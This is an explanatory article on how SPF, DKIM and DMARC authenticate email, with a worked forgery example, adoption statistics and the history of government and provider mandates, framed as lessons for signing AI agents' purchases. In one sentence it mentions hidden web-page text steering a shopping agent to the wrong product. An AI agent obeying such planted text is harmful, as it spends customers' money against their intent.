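# What email authentication teaches about authenticating the actions of AI agents

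## What a signature proves, and how SPF, DKIM and DMARC check a message

Email authentication is a set of checks that a mail server uses to test whether a message comes from the domain it names as its sender. A domain is a registered internet name, such as `ietf.org`. The three main checks are SPF, DKIM and DMARC. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending organisation adds a digital signature to each message. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) checks whether the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the sender address the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to set aside or refuse mail that fails. Email ran for decades without these checks, but large mailbox providers now require them of bulk senders.

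Mail servers, operating systems and online shops all have to decide whether data came from its claimed source before they act on it. An operating system faces this decision when a user opens a program that carries a well-known company's name, and an online shop faces it when an AI agent, software acting for a person, places an order in a customer's name. Software vendors addressed this with code signing, and several companies are now building signing schemes for agents that browse and buy. The history of email gives some idea of what happens when passing such a check becomes a requirement.

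### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature is a value computed from data with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signer generates the two keys together, keeps the private one secret and puts the public one where verifiers can find it. To sign a message, the signer's software first runs it through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). Nobody knows how to find two inputs that produce the same value. The software then combines this value, called the hash, with the private key to produce the signature. The verifier's software hashes the message it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature belongs to that hash.

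In RSA, a signature scheme that every standard DKIM implementation has to support, the arithmetic is short. The public key consists of a very large number $n$, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent $e$, usually 65537. The private key is another exponent, $d$. The signer picks it so that raising a number to the power $e$ undoes raising it to the power $d$, as long as one keeps only the remainder after division by $n$. For a hash $h$, padded to the length of $n$, the signature is

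$$s = h^{d} \bmod n,$$

and the verifier accepts it if

$$s^{e} \bmod n = h.$$

Anyone who could factor $n$ could work out $d$, but no publicly known method factors a well-chosen $n$ of 2048 bits in practical time.

A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed exactly this data. If somebody changes the account number in a signed payment instruction, the hash changes and the check fails. But the check does not identify the holder. A thief with a copy of the key can produce signatures that verifiers cannot distinguish from the owner's, and a verifier with the wrong public key will accept an impostor's signature. So every signing scheme needs some way to connect a key with a name. Software vendors mostly rely on certificate authorities, organisations that check an applicant's identity and vouch for its key. DKIM relies on the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public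 directory, where whoever controls a domain can publish short text records for any computer to look up.

### Authentication, authorisation, intent and reputation

A shop that wonders whether an order is genuine may be asking any of four questions, and it can answer only one of them directly from a signature. Suppose an AI agent orders a camera for €900 and signs the order with a key belonging to its operator, the company that runs the agent.

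Authentication establishes who holds the key. When the shop checks the signature, it learns that the order came from that operator and that nobody altered it on the way. Authorisation covers what the key holder may do; here, whether the customer allowed this agent to spend €900 at this shop from this card. The signature doesn't show that, so the shop needs a separate record of the permission.

Intent is whether the customer wanted this particular act. The agent may have stayed within the customer's €1,000 limit but bought something other than the camera bag the customer asked for, or hidden text on a web page may have steered it to the wrong product. In both cases the key and the permission are valid, but the purchase is not what the customer wanted. Finally, reputation is whether the party deserves trust at all. A fraudster can register a company, generate a key and put a valid signature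 on every order in that company's name.

Reputation does depend on authentication in one respect, because a record of good or bad conduct has to be attached to a stable name. Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, the standard for DKIM, make this their main case for signing mail. A verified domain gives the receiver a reliable identifier on which to base trust decisions, which unsigned mail lacks. They also consider it reasonable to give unauthenticated mail no trust and no positive reputation. That is close to default distrust, in which receivers refuse, set aside or flag whatever lacks authentication. But they say that software using DKIM results should not reject a message merely because its signature is missing or broken, since doing so would cause "severe interoperability problems".

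### The envelope sender and the From line

Mail servers exchange messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from the 1980s and has little built-in security. The sending server states who the sender is, and SMTP itself gives the receiving server no way to check. As a result, any machine that sends mail can use any domain name in each of the places where a sender's name appears (Kitterman, 2014, *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*).

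Two of those places matter most, the envelope sender and the From line. The envelope sender is the address that the sending server gives in SMTP's MAIL FROM command before it transmits the message. Servers use it to return mail they cannot deliver, and readers normally don't see it. The From line is part of the message, and mail programs display it. *From Matrix to Metrics*, a study of DMARC records by Länge, Ballreich and colleagues presented in February 2026, calls the two addresses envelope-From and message-From. It locates email spoofing in the second, where the attacker writes a trusted address and the reader believes it. The two addresses often differ for legitimate reasons. A company that hires a mailing service may want undeliverable mail to go back to the service but its own address to appear in the From line.

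Take an invented bank, North Bank, with the domain `northbank.example`. It wants to tell a customer, Ana, that her statement is ready. The bank's server, at the internet address 192.0.2.25, connects directly to the server of Ana's mailbox provider and transmits this:

```
MAIL FROM:<bounces@mail.northbank.example>
RCPT TO:<ana@mailbox.example>

From: North Bank <alerts@northbank.example>
To: ana@mailbox.example
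Subject: Your November statement is ready
Date: Tue, 1 Dec 2026 09:14:02 +0000

Your statement is ready. Sign in at https://northbank.example
```

The two lines at the top are the envelope, and everything below them is the message. Some time earlier the bank published three text records in the DNS, one for each check:

```
mail.northbank.example.
    TXT "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.16/28 include:spf.mailhouse.example -all"

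dec2026._domainkey.northbank.example.
    TXT "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIBIjANBgkqhkiG9w0B..."

_dmarc.northbank.example.
    TXT "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:dmarc@northbank.example"
```

### SPF: is this server on the domain's list?

SPF uses the internet address of the connecting machine, here 192.0.2.25, and the domain of the envelope sender, `mail.northbank.example`. The receiving server asks the DNS for that domain's text records and picks out the one that begins with `v=spf1`.

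The receiver then reads the terms from left to right and stops at the first that matches. The term `ip4:192.0.2.16/28` covers the sixteen addresses from 192.0.2.16 to 192.0.2.31. The bank's server is among them, so the check ends there with a pass. If the server's address were outside that range, the receiver would go on to `include:spf.mailhouse.example`, which refers to the record of a mailing company that the bank employs. The receiver evaluates that record separately, and only a pass counts as a match. Kitterman concedes that "include" was a poor name, because the receiver uses the result of the other record and does not copy its terms into the first. The last term, `-all`, matches every remaining address.

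The sign in front of a term determines the result when that term matches. A plus, which is the default and which most owners leave out, gives a pass. A minus gives a fail, which means the server is not allowed to use the domain. A tilde gives a "softfail", which means the server is probably not allowed to use it. A question mark means the owner declines to say either way. A domain without an SPF record produces "none". Two other results indicate errors, one for temporary DNS trouble and one for records that the receiver cannot interpret. To limit the load on the DNS, the standard allows at most ten terms that require further lookups, and a record that exceeds the limit produces an error.

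SPF is thus a list of authorised machines. The receiver can consult it before the text of the message arrives, so the check takes little work, but it covers nothing in the text, including the From line. Kitterman's standard defines what each result means but sets no binding rule for what a receiver does with it.

### DKIM: did the signing domain sign this text?

Before the message leaves the bank, its server adds one more header line (headers are the labelled lines above the text, such as From and Subject):

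```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; c=relaxed/relaxed;
    d=northbank.example; s=dec2026;
    h=from:to:subject:date;
    bh=(hash of the body); b=(signature)
```

The `d` tag names the domain that takes responsibility for the message. The `s` tag is a selector, a label that distinguishes one of the domain's keys from another. Selectors let a bank give its mailing company a separate key or replace an old key without interrupting its mail. The `h` tag lists the headers the server signed, which must include From.

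The server computes two hashes. It hashes the body and writes the result into `bh`. Then it hashes the listed headers together with the DKIM-Signature line itself, with `b` still empty. Because that line already contains the body's hash, this second hash covers the body as well. With $H$ for the hash function and $\Vert$ for joining data end to end,

$$\text{bh} = H(\text{body}), \qquad b = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private key}}\bigl(H(\text{signed headers} \,\Vert\, \text{DKIM-Signature line with empty } b)\bigr).$$

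Mail systems that relay a message may change its spacing or rewrap long lines, and either change would alter a hash of the raw text. The signer and verifier therefore convert the text to a standard form before hashing it. In the "simple" form, almost any change breaks the signature. The "relaxed" form, which North Bank chose for both headers and body, ignores differences in white space and in the wrapping of header lines. A signer can also use the `l` tag to sign only a given number of bytes from the start of the body. Crocker and colleagues provided this tag for mailing lists that append a footer, but they warn that if the length is zero, someone can replace the whole body without invalidating the signature.

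Ana's provider now does the following:

1. It reads `d` and `s` and asks the DNS for the text record at `dec2026._domainkey.northbank.example`. The tag `p` in that record holds the bank's public key. An empty `p` would mean that the bank had revoked the key.
2. It hashes the body it received and compares the result with `bh`.
3. It hashes the signed headers and uses the public key to test the signature in `b`.

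All three steps succeed, so DKIM reports success for `northbank.example`. The verifier trusts the key because it is published in the DNS under the bank's own domain, and no certificate authority is involved. This makes the scheme easy to deploy but only as secure as the DNS. Crocker and colleagues describe their security goals as modest compared with those of other signature systems.

If step 2 or 3 had failed, the standard would have called for the provider to treat the message as unsigned, because signatures can break in transit through no fault of the signer. Länge and colleagues point out that, as a result, a provider that receives an unsigned message under the bank's name cannot tell from DKIM whether the bank does not sign its mail or a criminal wrote the message.

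A second gap is that DKIM does not require the domain in `d` to match the domain in the From line. Its designers deliberately kept the signer separate from the author so that a relay, a contractor or a mailing list could also sign the messages it passed on. A message can therefore carry a valid signature from a domain that has nothing to do with its apparent author.

### DMARC: does the authenticated domain match the one the reader sees?

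DMARC closes both gaps. The current standard is RFC 9989 of May 2026. (RFCs are the numbered documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's technical standards.) It replaced an informational document of 2015, RFC 7489. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, define a pass by what they call alignment: the domain that SPF or DKIM authenticated must match the domain in the From line. In symbols, once the From domain has a DMARC record,

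$$\text{pass} \iff (\text{SPF passes and its domain aligns}) \ \text{or} \ (\text{some DKIM signature verifies and its domain aligns}).$$

One aligned result, from either SPF or DKIM, is enough for a message to pass DMARC. Herr and Levine still recommend that senders set up both, and they forbid domains with a reject policy from relying on SPF alone, because SPF usually fails when a forwarder relays a message.

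DMARC checks the From line, which forgers have abused for as long as email has existed. Herr and Levine justify this choice on the grounds that readers use the field to judge where a message came from, and that it is the only sender identifier every message must contain. The DMARC developers rejected a proposal to check the Sender header, which mailing lists can use to identify themselves, because many mail programs never show it, so an attacker could pass the check and still deceive the reader.

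Alignment comes in two grades. Strict alignment requires identical domains. Relaxed alignment, the default, requires only that both belong to the same organisational domain, roughly the name at the top of one owner's part of the DNS. Applied to mail whose From line shows `northbank.example`, the rules give these results:

| Domain that SPF or DKIM authenticated | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| `northbank.example` | aligned | aligned |
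| `mail.northbank.example` | aligned | not aligned |
| `parcel-notices.example` | not aligned | not aligned |

To find the organisational domain, the receiver looks for DMARC records at the full name, then removes one label at a time from the left and looks again. For `mail.northbank.example`, it checks `_dmarc.mail.northbank.example`, `_dmarc.northbank.example` and `_dmarc.example`. It usually takes the shortest name that has a record, here `northbank.example`, though registries and large organisations can use special tags to set the boundary elsewhere. A limit of eight queries prevents attackers from tying up receivers with very long names. The 2015 document suggested using a Public Suffix List instead, a list of endings such as `.co.uk` under which separate owners register names, but receivers could end up with different lists.

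According to Herr and Levine, nearly all domain owners find relaxed alignment sufficient. But it lets someone who gains control of the DNS records for even an obscure subdomain of the bank publish an SPF record there and send mail that passes DMARC as `northbank.example`.

For Ana's message the provider proceeds like this:

1. It takes the domain from the From line, `northbank.example`. (A message with no domain there, or with several, falls outside DMARC, and the provider has to deal with it by other means.)
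2. It looks up `_dmarc.northbank.example` and finds the bank's record. If neither this domain nor any above it had one, DMARC would not apply.
3. It collects the domains that the other two checks authenticated: `mail.northbank.example` from SPF and `northbank.example` from DKIM.
4. It compares each with the From domain. The DKIM domain is identical, and the SPF domain shares the same organisational domain, so both align and the message passes.

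If the bank had required strict SPF alignment by adding `aspf=s` to its DMARC record, the SPF result would no longer count, but the message would still pass because of its DKIM signature.

#### What the owner can ask for

The domain owner uses the `p` tag in the record to state how it would like receivers to handle mail that fails. With `p=none`, a monitoring policy, the owner states no preference, and receivers must not change how they handle mail because of the record. The other two values are enforcement policies. With `p=quarantine`, the owner declares failing mail suspicious, and receivers usually put it in the spam folder. With `p=reject`, the owner declares that a failure clearly shows an invalid use of the domain. Länge and colleagues describe how each policy affects an attacker who forges the bank's address. Under `none`, the attack proceeds as if there were no record. Under `quarantine`,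 the victim may never look at the message, and under `reject`, the receiving server refuses it before delivery.

Other tags refine the request. An owner can set a separate policy for subdomains (`sp`) and for subdomains that do not exist (`np`). If a bank sets `p=reject` but `sp=none`, an attacker can still invent `support.northbank.example` and send mail from it. With `t=y`, an owner signals a test and asks receivers to apply the policy one level below the stated one, so reject becomes quarantine. The `t` tag replaces an older tag, `pct`, which let an owner request the policy for only a percentage of failing messages. Receivers seldom applied percentages other than 0 and 100 accurately.

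These policies are requests, and the receiver decides whether to follow them. Herr and Levine say that a receiver must not refuse a message solely because the domain's policy is `p=reject`. It must also weigh other evidence, such as the domain's usual sending pattern, and without such evidence it must treat the failing message as if the policy were quarantine. They set this rule because legitimate mail also fails the check, especially when it passes through a forwarder or mailing list.

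#### Aggregate reports

A domain's owner cannot see how thousands of other organisations handle its mail, so the `rua` tag in the DMARC record gives an address where receivers can send aggregate reports. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) Aggregate Reporting*, Brotman's companion standard of the same month, defines these reports as XML documents, which are structured text that programs process more easily than people do. They summarise the mail that arrived under the domain's name, by source and by result. Herr and Levine want receivers to send them at least once a day, but receivers are not obliged to. The owner can also request reports on individual failed messages, but most receivers refuse because these may expose the contents of private mail.

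One day's report for North Bank might list 48,000 messages from the bank's own servers, all of which passed, and 640 from 198.51.100.20, all of which failed. The 640 may be an attack, or they may just as easily be payslips from a contractor that nobody mentioned to the bank's mail administrators. Herr and Levine expect such surprises in all but the simplest organisations, so they advise domain owners to begin with `p=none`, read the reports, and fix every legitimate stream that fails before moving to enforcement. This can take many months for a domain that sends some of its mail only rarely.

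### A forged copy of the bank's message

A criminal has received a genuine statement notice and wants to send it to Ana with a different link. He owns the domain `parcel-notices.example` and a server at 203.0.113.77, and he has published a correct SPF record for them:

```
parcel-notices.example.   TXT "v=spf1 ip4:203.0.113.77 -all"
```

His server connects to Ana's provider and sends:

```
MAIL FROM:<info@parcel-notices.example>
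RCPT TO:<ana@mailbox.example>

From: North Bank <alerts@northbank.example>
To: ana@mailbox.example
Subject: Your November statement is ready
Date: Tue, 1 Dec 2026 09:14:02 +0000

Your statement is ready. Sign in at https://parcel-notices.example/login
```

In Ana's mail program, the sender looks the same as on the bank's own message. SPF passes because the provider looks up the domain in the envelope, `parcel-notices.example`, and finds the criminal's server on the criminal's own list. If he copied the bank's DKIM-Signature line, that signature fails because he changed the link and the body no longer produces the hash in `bh`. But he can add his own signature with `d=parcel-notices.example`, and it verifies. A provider that checked only whether SPF and DKIM passed would see two passes.

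DMARC detects the forgery because the From line shows `northbank.example`, while SPF and DKIM both authenticated `parcel-notices.example`, and the two names have no organisational domain in common. The message fails, and the provider checks the bank's policy, which is `p=reject`. If the provider's other evidence also points to fraud, it refuses the message during the SMTP session with a reply such as `550 5.7.1 Email rejected per DMARC policy for northbank.example`. Otherwise, under the standard, it quarantines the message.

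The criminal gains nothing by putting the bank's domain in the envelope as well. The provider would then check the bank's SPF record, which doesn't list 203.0.113.77, and SPF would fail under the record's `-all`. To get a pass as `northbank.example`, he would need a server on the bank's list, the bank's private key, or control over either the relevant DNS records or the DNS answers the provider receives. An account at the bank would also work, because the bank's server signs whatever its logged-in users send, and the checks authenticate the domain, not the person or department named before the @ sign.

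He can more easily write from his own domain, with "North Bank" as the display name. SPF and DKIM then authenticate the same domain that Ana sees if she looks at the address, and the message passes DMARC if he publishes a DMARC record for that domain. Herr and Levine place display names and lookalike domains outside DMARC's scope. They write that a pass indicates only that the owner of the domain in the From line authorised its use for that message. It implies no judgement about the message or the owner and does not guarantee that delivering the mail would be "safe or desirable". Receivers may still reject or quarantine mail that passes.

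## How email authentication went from voluntary to required

For about twenty years, domain owners could get most of their mail delivered without SPF, DKIM or DMARC. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to publish the strictest DMARC policy, and from 2024 the largest mailbox providers required bulk senders to have a DMARC record. The providers accepted a monitoring-only policy, and a large share of domain owners adopted nothing stricter.

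### Three standards in two decades

SPF and the forerunner of DKIM both date from about 2003, when spammers routinely forged sender addresses. That year, Meng Weng Wong, who ran an email forwarding company, merged two earlier proposals into SPF. Yahoo was developing DomainKeys, a scheme for signing messages, and Cisco had a similar scheme. The two companies combined their designs, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the result as DKIM in 2007. The IETF published SPF as an experiment in 2006 and moved it to the standards track, for specifications it endorses, in 2014.

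Domain owners still lacked a good way to tell receivers what to do with mail that failed authentication. The IETF tried an addition to DKIM called ADSP (Author Domain Signing Practices), but retired it in 2013 (Hu and Wang, *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, 2018). A group of companies that included Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and PayPal released DMARC in January 2012. The IETF published it in 2015 as an informational document, a category that carries no endorsement, and didn't put it on the standards track until May 2026. By then Google and Yahoo had required DMARC records for about two years.

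### Adoption while it was voluntary

Anyone can measure the use of SPF and DMARC from outside, because the records are at predictable names in the DNS. DKIM is harder to survey because finding a domain's key requires knowing the selector, and as Hu and Wang point out, selectors appear only in the headers of signed messages.

Hu and Wang looked up the million most popular domains on Alexa, a commercial ranking of websites, in January and October 2017. Länge and colleagues scanned the first 100,000 registered domains on Tranco, a ranking made for researchers, every day from April to December 2025. The third set of figures comes from *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026). Berezin runs a measurement project at the firm Live Direct Marketing and uses daily DNS snapshots of the Tranco top million that the Dutch project OpenINTEL collects.

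| Date | Sample | SPF record | DMARC record | DMARC enforcement policy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Alexa top million | 40% | 1.1% | no figure | earlier studies cited by Hu and Wang |
| October 2017 | Alexa top million | 45.0% (valid) | 4.6% (valid) | 1.0% | Hu and Wang |
| April 2025 | Tranco top 100,000 | no figure | 55.0% (valid) | 25.8% | Länge and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Tranco top million | about 62% | about 46% | about 22% | Berezin |

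All percentages are shares of the whole sample, including domains that send no mail. The rows do not form a single trend because the samples and the definitions of enforcement differ. The 2026 figure is lower because its list is ten times as long and lower-ranked domains adopt DMARC less often, not because owners withdrew their records. For enforcement, the 2017 figure includes every record with `p=quarantine` or `p=reject`. The 2026 figure leaves out domains that apply the policy to only some of their mail, and the 2025 figure also leaves out domains that exempt their subdomains.

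In 2017, almost half of the top million domains had a valid SPF record, but fewer than one in twenty had a valid DMARC record, and more than three quarters of those DMARC records said `p=none`. Providers could hardly refuse unauthenticated mail when most legitimate domains had not set up authentication. Hu and Wang sent forged messages to accounts at 35 popular providers and found that 33 of them would deliver such mail to the inbox under some conditions. They concluded that providers tended to prioritize delivery when they could not reliably authenticate a message. Domain owners had little to gain from publishing a record as long as receivers delivered forgeries anyway.

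### The federal order to reject

On 16 October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security issued a binding operational directive, an order that federal civilian agencies must obey. CISA's *BOD 18-01*, which the department's cybersecurity agency now publishes, set out a timetable:

- Within 30 days, each agency had to submit a plan.
- Within 90 days, every domain an agency had registered needed valid SPF and DMARC records, with at least `p=none` and an address for reports.
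- Within one year, by 16 October 2018, all of these domains and every host that sent mail had to have `p=reject`.

The directive also covered encryption on mail and web servers. It did not apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems. Agencies had to report their progress every 30 days, and the department scanned their domains to check. CISA treats `p=none` as a temporary setting that is useful only if the domain owner collects reports.

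Three companies that sell email security published counts around the deadline. Agari, now part of Fortra, tracked 1,144 federal domains. Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) reports that about 18% of federal domains had a DMARC record when the directive came out, and fewer than 10% had a reject policy. A year later, 85% had a record and 74% had `p=reject`. Valimail's count was less favourable, with 655 of 1,315 domains fully compliant a week before the deadline, according to MediaPost's *Half of all federal agencies are ready for DMARC*. Only 4% had a policy that blocked forged mail the year before. SecurityWeek's *Many Federal Agencies Fail to Meet DMARC Implementation Deadline* (2018) reports that Proofpoint put compliance at just over 60% of 1,311 domains.

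The totals differ partly because the firms used different lists and tests. Proofpoint, for example, also checked SPF. But the firms agree that the share of domains with a reject policy rose from a small minority to half or more within a year. The department's own numbers, which MeriTalk (2018) reported, are consistent with this and show the share of federal .gov domains with any DMARC record rising from 20% to 87%.

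Much of this progress was easy, because agencies complied fastest where they did not risk losing genuine mail. Valimail found that 63% of the compliant domains were not used for email at all, SecurityWeek reported. An agency can publish `p=reject` for such a domain in minutes. This is still worth doing, since a criminal can put an unused government domain in the From line as easily as a busy one. Of the 278 lagging domains in Agari's count, which had no record or only `p=none`, all but 28 actively sent mail.

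*Information Technology*, a 2020 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, analyzed the department's scans and found that by May 2019 agencies had completed each email and web requirement on about 83% to 99% of their domains. Yet only 7% of the 83 agencies met every requirement on every domain. The 7% figure is weak evidence about DMARC, because one missing setting on one website disqualified an agency. More than 50 agencies, for instance, depended on email vendors that did not let them switch off an outdated cipher. But officials, who arranged training, told GAO's auditors that many agencies had struggled with DMARC because it was complex. Between October 2018 and May 2019, three agencies reached full compliance and three others lost it.

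### The mailbox providers ask for a record

Google could not give orders to people who send mail to Gmail, as the government could to the owners of some 1,300 domains, but it could refuse to deliver their messages. In 2022 it began to require some form of authentication on all mail to Gmail addresses. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reported that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%. The same announcement, of 3 October 2023, set stricter rules for bulk senders, defined as those who send more than 5,000 messages to Gmail addresses in one day. Yahoo announced similar rules at the same time.

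According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, all messages from the same registered domain count toward the threshold, so a company that sends 2,500 from its main domain and 2,500 from its subdomain for promotions is a bulk sender. A domain that reaches the threshold once keeps that status permanently. The rules cover mail to personal Gmail accounts but not to Google Workspace, the version that companies and schools use.

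A bulk sender must set up both SPF and DKIM, and at least one must align with the domain in the From line. The sender also needs a DMARC record, for which `p=none` is enough. The sender's own mail must therefore pass DMARC, but the sender does not have to ask receivers to refuse forgeries. Google also added two rules unrelated to authentication. Marketing mail must offer one-click unsubscribe, and the share of messages that users report as spam must stay below 0.3%.

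Google enforced its sender rules gradually. In February 2024 it began returning temporary errors for some of the mail that broke them. It planned to phase in outright rejection from April, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection* (2024). Google promised not to enforce the requirement for a DMARC record before June 2024. In November 2025 it tightened enforcement and warned that noncompliant senders would see both temporary and permanent rejections.

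Even now, a missing DMARC record carries a lighter penalty than a failed check. Google lists failure codes or the spam folder for mail that lacks SPF or DKIM, or whose From line doesn't align. For a missing DMARC record, its table of sanctions includes only the loss of help with delivery problems. A separate list includes an error code, 4.7.31, that Gmail uses when it slows down mail from domains without a DMARC record. Failed SPF and DKIM checks each have a second code for blocking the message permanently, but a missing DMARC record does not.

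Yahoo's rules resemble Google's, and Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* also promised gradual enforcement from February 2024. Länge and colleagues put Yahoo's threshold at 5,000 messages a day, but Yahoo declines to give a number and says only "a significant volume". Yahoo counts forged messages towards that volume and advises owners of domains that forgers use to adopt an enforcement policy.

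Microsoft followed a year later with *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (2025), a post of 2 April that covered its consumer addresses at outlook.com, hotmail.com and live.com. According to Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*, mail from large senders must pass both SPF and DKIM, and the domain must have a DMARC record. Sources differ on what happens to mail that fails. Microsoft revised its plan a few days before the rules took effect on 5 May, and BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported that Microsoft would reject failing mail outright from that day. But according to Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, such mail goes to the junk folder first, and Microsoft may reject it if the sender does not fix the problem.

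| Who set the requirement | Whom it covers | DMARC policy required | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Homeland Security | federal civilian agencies | `p=none`, then `p=reject` | January and October 2018 |
| Google | senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | at least `p=none` | February and June 2024; stricter from November 2025 |
| Yahoo | senders of a large but unstated volume | at least `p=none` | February 2024 |
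| Microsoft | senders of more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer accounts | at least `p=none` | May 2025 |

### Less unauthenticated mail, and many records that do nothing

Google's rules had a large effect on the mail it receives. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* (2024) repeats the results Google gave *Forbes* in the autumn of 2024. Google said that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders followed the recommended practices. If the 65% and the 265 billion cover the same mail over the same period, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived.

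Only Google can count this mail, and the totals do not show what happened to the unauthenticated messages that disappeared. Some were surely legitimate newsletters that are now signed. Spammers may have stopped sending others, or authenticated them under their own domains, so a fall in unauthenticated mail does not necessarily mean a fall in fraud.

In the first sixty days of 2024, Valimail saw 2.5 million domains respond by publishing new authentication records or DMARC policies. It complained that most email marketers chose `p=none` and gave no address for reports. Valimail has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells services that help domains move beyond that setup, but independent scans found the same pattern.

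Länge and colleagues sorted DMARC records by what they do for two groups of people. For the person who receives a forged message, they distinguished four levels of protection, and for the domain's owner they asked whether the record named an address for reports. That gives eight categories. A record counts as offering no protection if either the main policy or the subdomain policy is `none`. On 1 April 2025 the 54,961 valid records in their sample divided as follows:

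| What receivers should do with forged mail | No report address | Report address |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, for the main domain or its subdomains | 15.5% | 35.7% |
| Quarantine or reject only some of it | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| At least quarantine all of it | 3.3% | 17.0% |
| Reject all of it | 2.9% | 23.8% |

About half the records thus gave recipients no protection. Some of their owners were no doubt preparing to enforce, since `p=none` with reports is the recommended starting point. But the owners of the 15.5% in the upper left corner of the table received no reports, so they could not have been preparing this way.

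The share of the 100,000 sampled domains in the lower right corner, the category the study treats as the goal, rose from 13.1% in April to 14.8% in December. Over the same months, the share with any DMARC record, including a few made unusable by syntax errors, rose from 55.6% to 58.4%. Microsoft's deadline fell in the second month of the scans, so it may account for some of the new records. If full protection kept spreading at its April-to-December pace, it would reach half of these domains in about fourteen more years.

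Because they scanned every day, Länge and colleagues could also follow individual domains. Over the eight months, 89.3% never changed category. That figure overstates owners' neglect, since it includes domains that already had full protection and many that had no record and perhaps sent no mail. The domains that began with `p=none` and reports are a better measure, because their owners had taken the recommended first step. Of these 19,625 domains, 968 had reached full protection by December and another 1,257 had moved to quarantining all forged mail with reports, about 11% in total.

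Of the 4,069 domains that published their first valid record during the study, 63% began in one of the two categories that provide no protection, and 12% began with full protection. The scans also found 73 domains whose only change was from full protection back to monitoring, possibly because legitimate mail had begun to fail, although DNS records don't show the reason.

Berezin found much the same on the longer list. On 18 July 2026, 458,467 of the million domains had a DMARC record, and 46.9% of those asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail. The most common record of all, on 58,064 domains, read in full:

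```
v=DMARC1; p=none;
```

Another 32,682 domains had the same text without the last semicolon. The two versions make up a fifth of all the records he found, and neither contains a report address. Berezin thinks they are templates that people copied to satisfy a checklist and never looked at again. He sees a jump in adoption when Google's and Yahoo's rules came in, and concludes that the rules led domains to publish records but not to enforce them.

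His evidence for a standstill is weak, however, because it covers only thirty days. The enforced share fell by 0.44 percentage points in that time, but a share can fall when new owners publish `p=none` even if nobody weakens a policy. In October 2017 Hu and Wang counted about 10,200 domains with an enforcement policy in the Alexa top million. Berezin's percentages imply about 215,000 in the Tranco top million of 2026. The lists differ, but not by enough to explain a twentyfold increase. Many owners moved to enforcement even though the providers never asked them to.

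By Agari's count, 74% of federal domains had `p=reject` after one year. In April 2025, about seven years after the federal push, the figure for the top 100,000 domains, counted the same way, was 16.1%. The stricter federal requirement explains only part of the gap. The department also oversaw a limited number of domains that answered to one government, and it checked on them constantly. Google and Microsoft cannot supervise millions of unrelated companies that way.

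### Who pays and who benefits

A company that moves from `p=none` to `p=reject` has to trace and fix all its legitimate mail, and if it overlooks a contractor that sends its invoices or payslips, they won't arrive. Most of the benefit goes to the people who would have received forged mail and the providers that would have had to filter it. A bank also benefits, because criminals use its name to rob its customers, but a garden centre that nobody impersonates gains almost nothing. Either can meet the providers' demand for a record by publishing one line of text, without moving to `p=reject`.

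Small operators feel the imbalance most. Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for his family's domains, commented on Berezin's article that he had considered `p=quarantine` but feared it would worsen the trouble he already had getting Google and Microsoft to accept his mail. He added that he had no time to process the reports. Berezin replied that the change was safer than it felt for properly aligned mail, and that only mailing-list traffic would really suffer.

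The providers have reasons to require nothing stricter than `p=none`. Once bulk mail passes SPF or DKIM with alignment, their spam filters have a reliable domain name to judge the sender by. A reject policy would protect users from more forgeries, but it would also block genuine mail when a sender makes a mistake, and users would then complain to the provider. When a reader asked why a stricter policy was not compulsory, Microsoft answered that it wanted to tighten authentication over time without major disruption to email. It said it had left out business customers because their complicated mail routes can break DMARC.

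That exemption matters because the same two companies handle so much business mail. Berezin calculated that, of the domains that accept mail, 21.8% receive it through Google Workspace and 16.8% through Microsoft 365, a combined 38.6%. The next company he could identify, Proofpoint, has 1.9%. The share of domains that run their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in 2026. These are percentages of domains, not of messages or people, and they mostly reflect the business accounts that Google's and Microsoft's bulk-sender rules exempt. Consumer addresses, which the rules do cover, share a handful of domains such as gmail.com and outlook.com, so they barely affect the percentages.

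Bulk senders therefore cannot avoid the two companies' consumer services, and the companies could extend the same rules to more than a third of the other domains that receive mail. Google has indicated that its next step for consumer mail will probably be to require alignment from both SPF and DKIM instead of either one. Bulk senders would then have to authenticate their messages more thoroughly, but they could still leave their policy at `p=none`.

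## Yahoo's reject policy of 2014 and the damage to mailing lists

On Friday 4 April 2014, Yahoo changed the policy for its users' domain, `yahoo.com`, from `p=none` to `p=reject`. Yahoo was now asking every other mail system to refuse messages that showed a yahoo.com address in the From line but failed DMARC. Receivers that complied refused forged mail, but they also refused genuine messages that Yahoo users had posted to mailing lists, which are servers that forward each message sent to one address to all subscribers. After these refusals, list software began to unsubscribe people at other providers who had sent nothing.

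### What Yahoo was trying to stop

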